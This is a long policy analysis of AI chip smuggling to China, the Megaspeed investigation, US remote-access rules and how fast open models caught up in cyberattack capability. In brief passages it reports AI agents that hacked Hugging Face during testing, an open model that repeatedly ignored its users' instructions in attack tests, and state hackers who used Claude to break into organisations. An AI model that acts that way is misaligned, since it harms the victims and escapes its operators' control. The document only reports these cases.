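If 150,000 of the 282,000 really arrived and 80% of smuggling is detected, the total smuggled is about 190,000. At 25%, Epoch AI's central guess, it is 600,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million. The 25% guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it could easily be far off.

The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. It gives about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the full version of the first method.

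Two earlier estimates are similar. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025) summarises Grunewald and Tim Fist's work for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An analyst at ChinaTalk later extended their work to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
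| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six. At the prices in the largest criminal case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

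Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is about right for Nvidia, since the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were roughly 3% of the world's AI compute. But Epoch AI's figures imply that China had got only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Smuggled chips would then make up about 35% of China's total, or between 19% and 57% across the range of smuggling estimates. Huang said China had plenty of compute, but a good deal of it therefore came from chips he said weren't getting there.

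### Who is accused

Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute on Epoch AI's list. The larger involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, the month before the interview, prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling servers to China. They allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, though in the indictment they trace only $510 million worth to China. Grunewald points out that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and that Thailand, where the company that reportedly received them was based, had only a few hundred megawatts in total.

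The other large case is Megaspeed. The smaller ones include Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. Its chief executive has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) count 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration.

According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald describes, Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which got them from an offshoot of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify direct purchases by universities and research institutions as another likely route for banned chips.

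### Renting instead of importing

A Chinese lab can train a model on chips outside China by sending its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia and getting the trained parameters back. None of the smuggling estimates include this compute.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's compute. If that is right, Epoch AI's figures would imply that the rented chips amount to very roughly 300,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, although the two estimates cover different periods.

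Renting gives Washington more control than smuggling does, since the chips stay in a known building in a country that wants more of them. The Chinese customer could also lose access whenever the rules change. But while the contract lasts, the lab can train the same models it could train with chips at home.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, legally rented a large number of chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and US officials suspect that it also smuggled chips. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald cites. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral.

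According to the government's joint statement, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. That October, the New York Times published an investigation of Megaspeed, and Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, cited it in a letter asking the Commerce Secretary to look into the company. Cotton wrote that US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

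Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the government's request. It found about 86,000 of the chips, but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but did not give a number. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

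If Nvidia's later count is right, the best-known evidence against Megaspeed mostly disappears, and the compute on Epoch AI's list falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. Epoch AI's overall estimate would fall by less, because Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling to them without a licence. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't find that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

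### Huang's resignation and return

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to tell where exported chips end up. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted, and Megaspeed said it complied with the law.

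The suspicions about the former executive remain largely unproven. Huang denies that he gave her confidential information or suspected any link to Chinese intelligence. Jing Yang, the Asia bureau chief of the Information, told Leong in December that she had seen no "smoking-gun evidence" on whether the woman was a spy. The Information had reported that the former executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion, but that report relies on two people who know her.

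Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, days after its chair said it didn't intend to. President Trump said he had "convinced" the directors (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia announced that, with input from senior US officials, the board was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk, but this did not establish where the chips went. A committee of independent directors is still investigating, and Nvidia is looking for its first chief compliance officer. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission has also opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia misled investors.

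### What Huang said about diversion

On May 17, 2025, Bloomberg reported Huang as saying there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he told senators in December 2026 that he had first learned of the government's Megaspeed investigation in 2024. An investigation isn't proof of smuggling, so he may have believed what he said in May. But he didn't mention the investigation, which his listeners would most have wanted to know about, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks.

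He was still confident on November 6, 2026, when Bloomberg quoted him as saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips.

Huang gave a different account to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, two days after House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. He acknowledged publicly for the first time that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public, he answered, "It was not a lie," and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

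He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules and that, as far as he knew, it had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought would pass them on to China. CBS News reports that he also had "great confidence" in Nvidia's customers. These statements are consistent if the smuggling happens later, after a customer has built the chips into a server and sold it. NPR reports that he made this argument, saying that Nvidia can't control how its chips move through the supply chain. But Supermicro is a direct customer and Aperia was an official partner, so his confidence was misplaced if the charges in those cases hold up.

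Under US export rules, a company can "know" about a violation if it was aware of a high probability of one or deliberately avoided finding out, so what Nvidia believed doesn't settle whether it complied, either. Huang testified that Nvidia dropped Megaspeed because the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". That supports him on what Nvidia did after June 2025, but investigators face the harder question of what Nvidia should have noticed while it was selling Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of chips.

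Warren asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling, and he said, "Not that I recall." The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he didn't appear at a hearing on December 17.

### The rule on remote access

On November 15, between Huang's resignation and his return, the Commerce Department released a rule against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. Two days before the rule's release, PBS News' *Bessent accuses Lutnick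 of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026) covered a public fight between the heads of the Treasury and Commerce departments.

Under the rule, a supplier has needed a licence since November 19 for advanced chips that it knows will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, added up across all the chips serving such customers at one site or at sites that work as one (from the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

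An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, they would take over ten years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run. The rule is therefore strict enough to stop a lab from legally renting a cluster to train a frontier model. It should restrict inference less, because separate sites can each serve their own users without working together.

Three other provisions address weaknesses that the Megaspeed case exposed:

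- The rule still applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has received the chips.
- Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is an American-owned company.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or risk losing access to future chips.

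Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule contains "contestable" claims about whether earlier rentals were legal. Companies that relied on the usual reading could face penalties or challenge the government in court.

A data centre's owner can hide its real customers more easily than it can hide the building. These companies' demand for more American chips next year is the best tool for enforcing the rule. Jing Yang told Leong she had seen no sign that the government would drop the rule now that Huang was back. Congress is working on its own version.

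### Finding the chips

Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect where its chips are. He gave few details, but the general method for checking a location remotely is simple. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = round-trip time × 100 kilometres per millisecond

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can't be more than 500 kilometres away. China's nearest coast is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't in China.

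This can prove that a chip is where it should be, but it can't locate a chip that has gone offline. A smuggler can leave a server disconnected, and a legitimate owner may do the same for security reasons. But knowing which 5,000 of 136,000 chips have stopped responding makes an inspector's job much easier.

Inspections alone have a mixed record. One order on Epoch AI's list, for 2,400 chips, was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts those chips among the allegedly smuggled. An inspection at installation does little to prevent someone from moving the servers later.

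### Futile controls or weak enforcement

All this could mean that the controls can't work. By Epoch AI's central estimates, smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 and gave people more reason to smuggle. Each new rule has also needed another to support it. Mueller predicted this, arguing that officials would have to extend the controls to more and more of the digital economy. The remote-access rule now covers ordinary cloud companies in five more countries.

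The other reading is that the demand was enormous and the government barely tried to enforce the controls. Officials began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and blacklisted it in November 2026, after the scandal became front-page news. In May 2025 they announced that they wouldn't enforce the previous administration's worldwide licensing system for AI chips and would replace it, but the rule that closed the rental gap came 18 months later. The big alleged cases weren't subtle, either. An ordinary audit should catch a company that orders more servers than it could plausibly plug in.

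The second reading fits the evidence better, mainly because the controls held back much more than they let through. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the compute smuggled in 2025 would have cost about $8.5 billion. Huang put the Chinese market that American companies were missing at $50 billion, so smugglers supplied perhaps a sixth of it. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price, so a lab may get only half to two-thirds as many chips for its money. Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays within days of the remote-access rule, which they would have had no reason to do if they could easily have bought smuggled chips instead.

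Better enforcement still might not stop most of the smuggling, because the cases investigators missed may consist of many small shipments that no audit would catch.

The leaks also complicate both Patel's and Huang's arguments about sales. Some of the Nvidia chips that China buys legally would replace smuggled ones, so legal sales would add less compute than Patel feared. Epoch AI found signs of this in July 2025, when demand on the unofficial market seemed to fall after Washington allowed H20 sales again. Chinese engineers with smuggled or rented Nvidia chips also still write software for CUDA, so Nvidia had lost far fewer Chinese developers than its official market share of zero would suggest. Strict enforcement would push more of them towards Huawei.

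## Whether chips that can train a Mythos-class model are like weapons material

How hard the United States should work to enforce the controls depends on how dangerous the chips are. Amodei has compared selling the chips to China to selling nuclear weapons, and Patel made a milder comparison, to enriched uranium. Huang rejected both comparisons.

### North Korea and Boeing

Amodei made his comparison at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a few days after the rule allowing H200 sales took effect. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (January 20, 2026) reports that he called the sales "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". TechRadar quotes the rest of the sentence, about "bragging that Boeing made the casings".

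The second half of Amodei's joke mocked the argument about the American tech stack by suggesting it is no comfort that an American company made part of a bomb. Analytics India Magazine (2026) reports that he used the comparison in the Davos session "The Day After AGI", while questioning whether American chips abroad spread American influence. He was also criticising an investor in Anthropic. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) points out that Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion in the company.

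When Patel repeated the line in April, he said it was "like Boeing bragging that we're selling North Korea nukes" in Boeing's missile casings. The reference to missiles comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei used the comparison again later in January. Patel dropped "a bit" and made the manufacturer the one bragging. Saying this to Nvidia's chief executive turned a criticism of American policy into a criticism of his company. Huang answered, "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy."

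Huang had a point that chips aren't literally like nuclear weapons. An H200 is a component, while a nuclear weapon is a finished product with one use. The first H200s delivered in China went to ByteDance and Tencent, which mostly run consumer apps.

### Uranium, memory chips and electricity

Patel then compared compute to enriched uranium, which also has good and bad uses, and said that "we still don't want to send enriched uranium to other countries". Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and illogical. He later said that China could make the chips itself.

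The United States does send enriched uranium to other countries, so Patel's premise was wrong. Most reactor fuel is 3% to 5% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons use about 90%. American regulators license exports of reactor fuel to countries that accept inspections and promise to use it peacefully. The United States also has a nuclear cooperation agreement with China. A government that treated chips like uranium would license some sales and check how buyers used the chips, which is closer to the January rule than to the ban Amodei wants.

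Patel later fell back on a more careful claim, that compute isn't a nuclear weapon but "enables a weapon of a kind". Huang answered that the same logic would cover microprocessors, electricity and DRAM. DRAM is the ordinary working memory in computers, and manufacturers also build HBM from it. Patel correctly replied that the United States controls the technology for the most advanced DRAM, since the October 2022 rules restricted equipment for Chinese factories that make DRAM at 18nm or below. Huang was also right to answer, "We sell a lot of DRAM and CPUs into China." American policy already lets companies sell common memory to China while withholding HBM and the best chipmaking tools.

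A reasonable test is to control an item only if China can't get enough of it elsewhere, the United States and its allies can withhold it, and the dangerous use needs a lot of it. Electricity fails this test because China has plenty and nobody can cut it off. Ordinary DRAM fails because Chinese companies make it. Advanced AI chips, HBM and EUV machines all pass for now, so controlling them doesn't justify controlling all electronics. The test also implies that the controls on chips should end if Huawei can one day make as many as its customers want.

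Huang also complained that people who describe AI as "somehow a nuclear bomb" make Americans hate and fear it. That may be true, and it's a good reason to choose comparisons carefully, but it doesn't show that the comparison is inaccurate.

### The comparison, feature by feature

| Feature | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and peaceful uses | Bombs and power stations, at different levels of enrichment | Cyberattacks and civilian services, on the same chips |
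| Can China make it? | Yes, for decades | Yes, but Huawei will make under 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 |
| Does harm need a threshold quantity? | Yes, about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at weapons grade for one bomb | No sharp one |
| Steps between the item and harm | Few at weapons grade, more for reactor fuel | Many |
| Do defenders gain from it? | Only by threatening to retaliate | Yes, by finding and repairing flaws |

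Uranium and chips both have good and bad uses, but chips are harder to supervise because their uses are harder to tell apart. An inspector can measure how enriched a batch of uranium is, and fuel that disappears from a reactor leaves a gap in the records. A chip can search for software flaws overnight and recommend videos in the morning, and nobody who examines it afterwards can tell what it was used for. A seller of chips would therefore learn much less from the kind of inspections that make uranium exports tolerable.

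Huang distinguishes chips from uranium by saying that China can make chips itself, but China also enriches its own uranium and tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. An American embargo on uranium would therefore hardly slow its weapons programme, whereas an embargo on chips deprives it of a lot of compute. In this respect, the case for withholding chips from China is stronger than the case for withholding uranium.

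The 25 kilograms in the table is the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency uses in its inspections as roughly enough for one bomb. A country with a tenth of that has no weapon. A buyer with fewer chips, however, can still train the same model over a longer period. If 32,000 chips of the H100's speed can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, 3,200 of them can finish it in 900 days, a delay of more than two years.

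Running a finished model takes even less. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the price of one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network at about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. An attempt with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which didn't get as far, cost $1.19.

Uranium is a poor comparison for Patel's own purposes. He was arguing that any extra compute helps a little, but uranium suggests a critical amount below which nothing happens. He had accused Huang of wrongly attributing that threshold view to him.

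The number of steps between a shipment of chips and a cyberattack matters less than it seems. Somebody has to build the cluster, collect data, train the model, aim it at a target with unrepaired flaws, and decide to attack. China already has the people and electricity for most of this, so the chip supply may be the only thing outsiders can block. But most chip buyers don't want to attack anyone, and nobody could say the same of a government that orders weapons-grade uranium for a secret programme.

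A trained model is also easier to spread than a bomb. Its owner can copy it at almost no cost, and once somebody publishes its weights, nobody can recall them. Even with controls on chips, China might get such a model without training one, by stealing it or copying its abilities.

The comparison is weakest on the last feature, although chips in China would mainly help Chinese defenders. Americans also benefit when a Chinese company finds a flaw in software that both countries use and reports it to the software's maintainers. They benefit less if the Chinese government hears first, and since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to tell the government about flaws in their own products within 48 hours.

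### What a seller is responsible for

A sale of machine tools to the Soviet Union in the 1980s is a better precedent than uranium. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke Western export rules by selling the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines and the electronics to run them. American officials said the machines let Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. Like AI chips, the machines were general-purpose tools that the buyer struggled to make for itself, and they were several steps removed from any harm. Some analysts later argued that Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so it is hard to tell how much the sale mattered. It would be just as hard to trace a Chinese cyberattack to a shipment of H200s.

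What a sale adds to the danger is easier to state than to measure:

expected harm = (chance of an attack with the sale − chance without it) × damage

If a shipment raised the chance of a $100 billion attack from 5% to 6% (invented numbers), it would add $1 billion in expected harm. That is a serious cost compared with the $2.4 billion worth of chips Nvidia sold China in one quarter, but it wouldn't rule out all sales regardless of their terms.

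Most of Huang's arguments are about the difference in brackets, which is close to zero if China already has enough compute or would buy the same amount from Huawei. Amodei's comparison to nuclear weapons is about the damage. Nuclear weapons can do so much damage that even a tiny increase in the chance of their use would be reason enough to refuse a sale, so anyone who accepts the comparison has already decided against selling chips before looking at the rest of the evidence. The damage from hacking alone is probably far smaller. Amodei's other fears, about AI that could control armies or watch a whole population, come closer to justifying the comparison, but they depend on models more powerful than Mythos Preview.

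When Patel described a Chinese lab using Nvidia's hardware to find flaws in American software first, Huang said, "It's not good. So let's not let it happen." He thought governments and researchers should prevent it by agreeing on limits. A seller several steps from the harm can reasonably leave some of the prevention to others, but it still has duties that only it can carry out, such as knowing who its customers are and noticing when one orders more servers than it can plug in. Nvidia's duties also grow with its market share, because a customer it turns away has few other places to buy chips.

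### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Patel's practical claim behind the analogy was that American labs reached Mythos-level skill first, and that their lead gave defenders time to repair software. Project Glasswing is the best evidence of how much they repaired in that time.

By May 22, six and a half weeks after the announcement, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

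Open-source software was a different story. Volunteers maintain much of it, and they had to check and repair whatever Anthropic sent them. The Decoder (2026) gives the counts for May, and the dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
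| Confirmed as real in review | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures include flaws found by Anthropic's other models. Some reports went straight to maintainers who had asked for them, without an outside review.

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about 3. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 outstanding flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. The true picture is probably somewhat better, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and had had little time to work on the newest reports. But a patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic said in May that several maintainers were badly overstretched and that some had asked it to slow down.

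Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, audited Anthropic's published records about five months into Project Glasswing. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws but the detailed ledger only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers had already fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. The security expert Bruce Schneier is harsher in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, where he calls the project a "fantastic PR move" and finds "something fishy about the data".

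Outsiders still have to take a lot on trust while Anthropic withholds the details of unrepaired flaws. Claude's ratings differ enough from the maintainers' that its counts of serious flaws should probably be cut by almost half, which would still leave a very large number of real ones.

It is less clear that defenders needed Mythos Preview to find these flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The jump coincides with the new model, but also with up to $100 million in free credits for using it. The start-up AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showed off. Mythos Preview also produced five reports on curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, but only one identified a real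 security flaw, which was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

Epoch AI, however, combined about 15 tests, most of them of exploit writing, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. So the new danger was mainly in attacking, and defenders could have started some of their spring repairs earlier with older models. Anthropic's announcement may have helped defenders as much as its model did, by persuading companies to pay for repairs.

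### How soon other models caught up

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. It gave about 150 more organisations access on June 2, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released a successor, Mythos 5, which was modestly better at such work. Two days after that, Epoch AI still treated the wide availability of these skills as hypothetical. The restriction had therefore lasted at least twice as long as the month Patel mentioned.

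The best way to compare the models is AISI's test "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No one defends the simulated network, so success shows that a model can attack small, weakly protected companies, but not that it can attack a well-run bank.

| Model | Released to the public | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
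| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 steps on average |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Never | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Finished 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Never | Finished 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | June 2026 | 11 steps on average |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | July 2026 | Finished 1 of 10, 17 steps on average |

The early Mythos Preview result comes from the AI Security Institute's (AISI) April report. The results for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). People disagreed about how special the model was largely because there were two versions.

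OpenAI needed about three weeks to match the early version. On April 30, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that, unlike Mythos, it was "generally available right now" (Willison, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) adds that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from its user. The later version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to its partners, kept a clear lead in writing exploits. By August, though, four publicly released American models had finished "The Last Ones", the best in 7 of 10 attempts.

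Chinese labs took longer. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3 never reached the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks based on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, while the best American models reached it in 20 on average.

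Moonshot closed most of that gap within months. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and published the parameters in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Since Mythos 5 is slightly better than Mythos Preview, a Chinese lab had probably matched Mythos Preview about six and a half months after Anthropic announced it.

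Moonshot had tried to prevent this. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that it cut hacking data before releasing the parameters. Either the cuts were small or much of the skill comes from being good at programming in general, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview.

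So Patel was right that defenders got time before a Chinese lab had such a model, and they got six and a half months, much more than he claimed. Anthropic's restraint gained them only a few weeks against other American labs. But a public model from OpenAI isn't the same risk as an open-weight one, because OpenAI can watch for misuse and ban users, while anyone can run Kimi K3.1 Pro privately and try to remove its remaining safeguards.

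It's impossible to tell how many of those months came from the chip controls, but the open-source figures allow a rough estimate of what losing one would mean. At the pace maintainers kept up between May and November, a month less would mean about 100 fewer patches in projects with thousands of known flaws. Large companies would also have less time to repair their own code, which probably matters more. If selling chips would bring a Chinese model forward by a month, the sales would do real harm, but not enough to turn a safe situation into a disaster.

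The leader also keeps improving while a rival catches up. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, after the six and a half months a rival needs to match the leader's earlier model, the leader's newest model can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long. Defenders with access to that model can search for flaws that the rival's model would miss.

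### Attacks so far

Chinese attackers have already used an American model instead of waiting for a Chinese one. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world and had broken into a few. The model was older and weaker than Mythos Preview. The attackers ran the attack through Anthropic's service, so they used American chips without importing any, and Anthropic stopped them by closing their accounts.

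The agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them. No export control could have prevented that attack either. The incident suggests that a lab with powerful models can cause serious trouble by accident in any country, whatever the government intends.

Weeks after GPT-5.5 went on sale, however, Epoch AI noted the sceptics' argument that its launch hadn't led to a "cyber catastrophe". That is mild evidence that a publicly available Mythos-class model is less dangerous than Anthropic feared, at least while its developer controls access. We can infer little from it about open-weight models of the same strength, which nobody could download before November.

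### Thousands of agents and open models

Huang responded to the original worry by telling Patel that finding bugs is "what AI is supposed to do," and he was delighted that it had become good at it. He expected every powerful AI agent to have thousands of others around it to keep it safe, and said it was "kind of insane" to imagine one running with nobody watching. He said start-ups and researchers would need open models to build those defences. Many of these models come from China, and he didn't want the United States to "suffocate" them.

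Glasswing supports the first part. The same skill that worries Patel let Mozilla fix 271 flaws in one release, and Anthropic expects software to end up far safer than it is now. Open models also help defenders, because a volunteer can run one without asking a company for access and a hospital can do so without sending its code to anyone. If small models can already find many flaws, as AISLE's results suggest, many defenders can search at the same time. Attackers also need good exploits, and open models were still much worse at those in the summer.

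But the guards Huang described watch an agent on behalf of its owner. A hostile government that sends agents to attack American companies won't use American guards to watch them, so the defence has to be on the companies' own networks. AISI's tests don't show how well that would work, because its older test networks had no active defenders. Its newer ones have stronger security, and both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 still made progress in them.

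Some open models are also hard for their own users to control. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and reported that it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model also completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. Some people who download such a model won't monitor it.

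The larger problem for Huang's argument is that defenders find bugs faster than they can fix them. More agents searching for bugs would add to the backlog that open-source maintainers already can't clear. Agents can also write patches. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code. Volunteer maintainers need money and help to do the same, because somebody still has to check that each patch doesn't break something else. If they could patch twice as fast, a three-month lead would protect as much of their software as a six-month lead does now, whatever Washington decides about chips.

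## Whether talks with China could do the work of export controls

Huang proposed diplomacy as the answer to the danger of Chinese hackers having a model like Mythos Preview. Early in the China chapter of Patel's interview, he called dialogue "probably the safest thing to do". He said talks between researchers were "glaringly missing" because Americans see China as an adversary, and that both countries should try to "agree on what not to use the AI for". Later, Patel asked why compute that could run zero-day attacks on all American software didn't count as a weapon. Huang replied that the solution was to talk to researchers, to China and to "all the countries" so that people wouldn't use the technology that way.

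Huang left out most of what an agreement needs. He didn't say whether labs or governments would make it, or whether it would cover two countries or all of them. He listed no banned uses, though he presumably had attacks on software in mind. He also didn't explain how the parties would check each other's compliance, or what would happen to a country that broke the agreement. Patel didn't ask about any of this, and next asked whether selling chips would lock in Chinese customers.

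It matters who takes part in the talks because AI researchers don't control what governments do with their models. Engineers at DeepSeek can influence what a model can do and who can download it, but not whether the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, uses it against an American power company. Researchers could agree on how to test and release models, but only governments can make promises about how they will use them.

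### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The two governments tried something similar in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The deal did not cover ordinary spying on each other's governments. The two governments also set up a hotline and twice-yearly meetings of senior officials on cybercrime, and promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations. The agreement had no inspectors or written penalties.

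Xi had reasons to sign it. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, and in the weeks before his visit American newspapers reported that the US government was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

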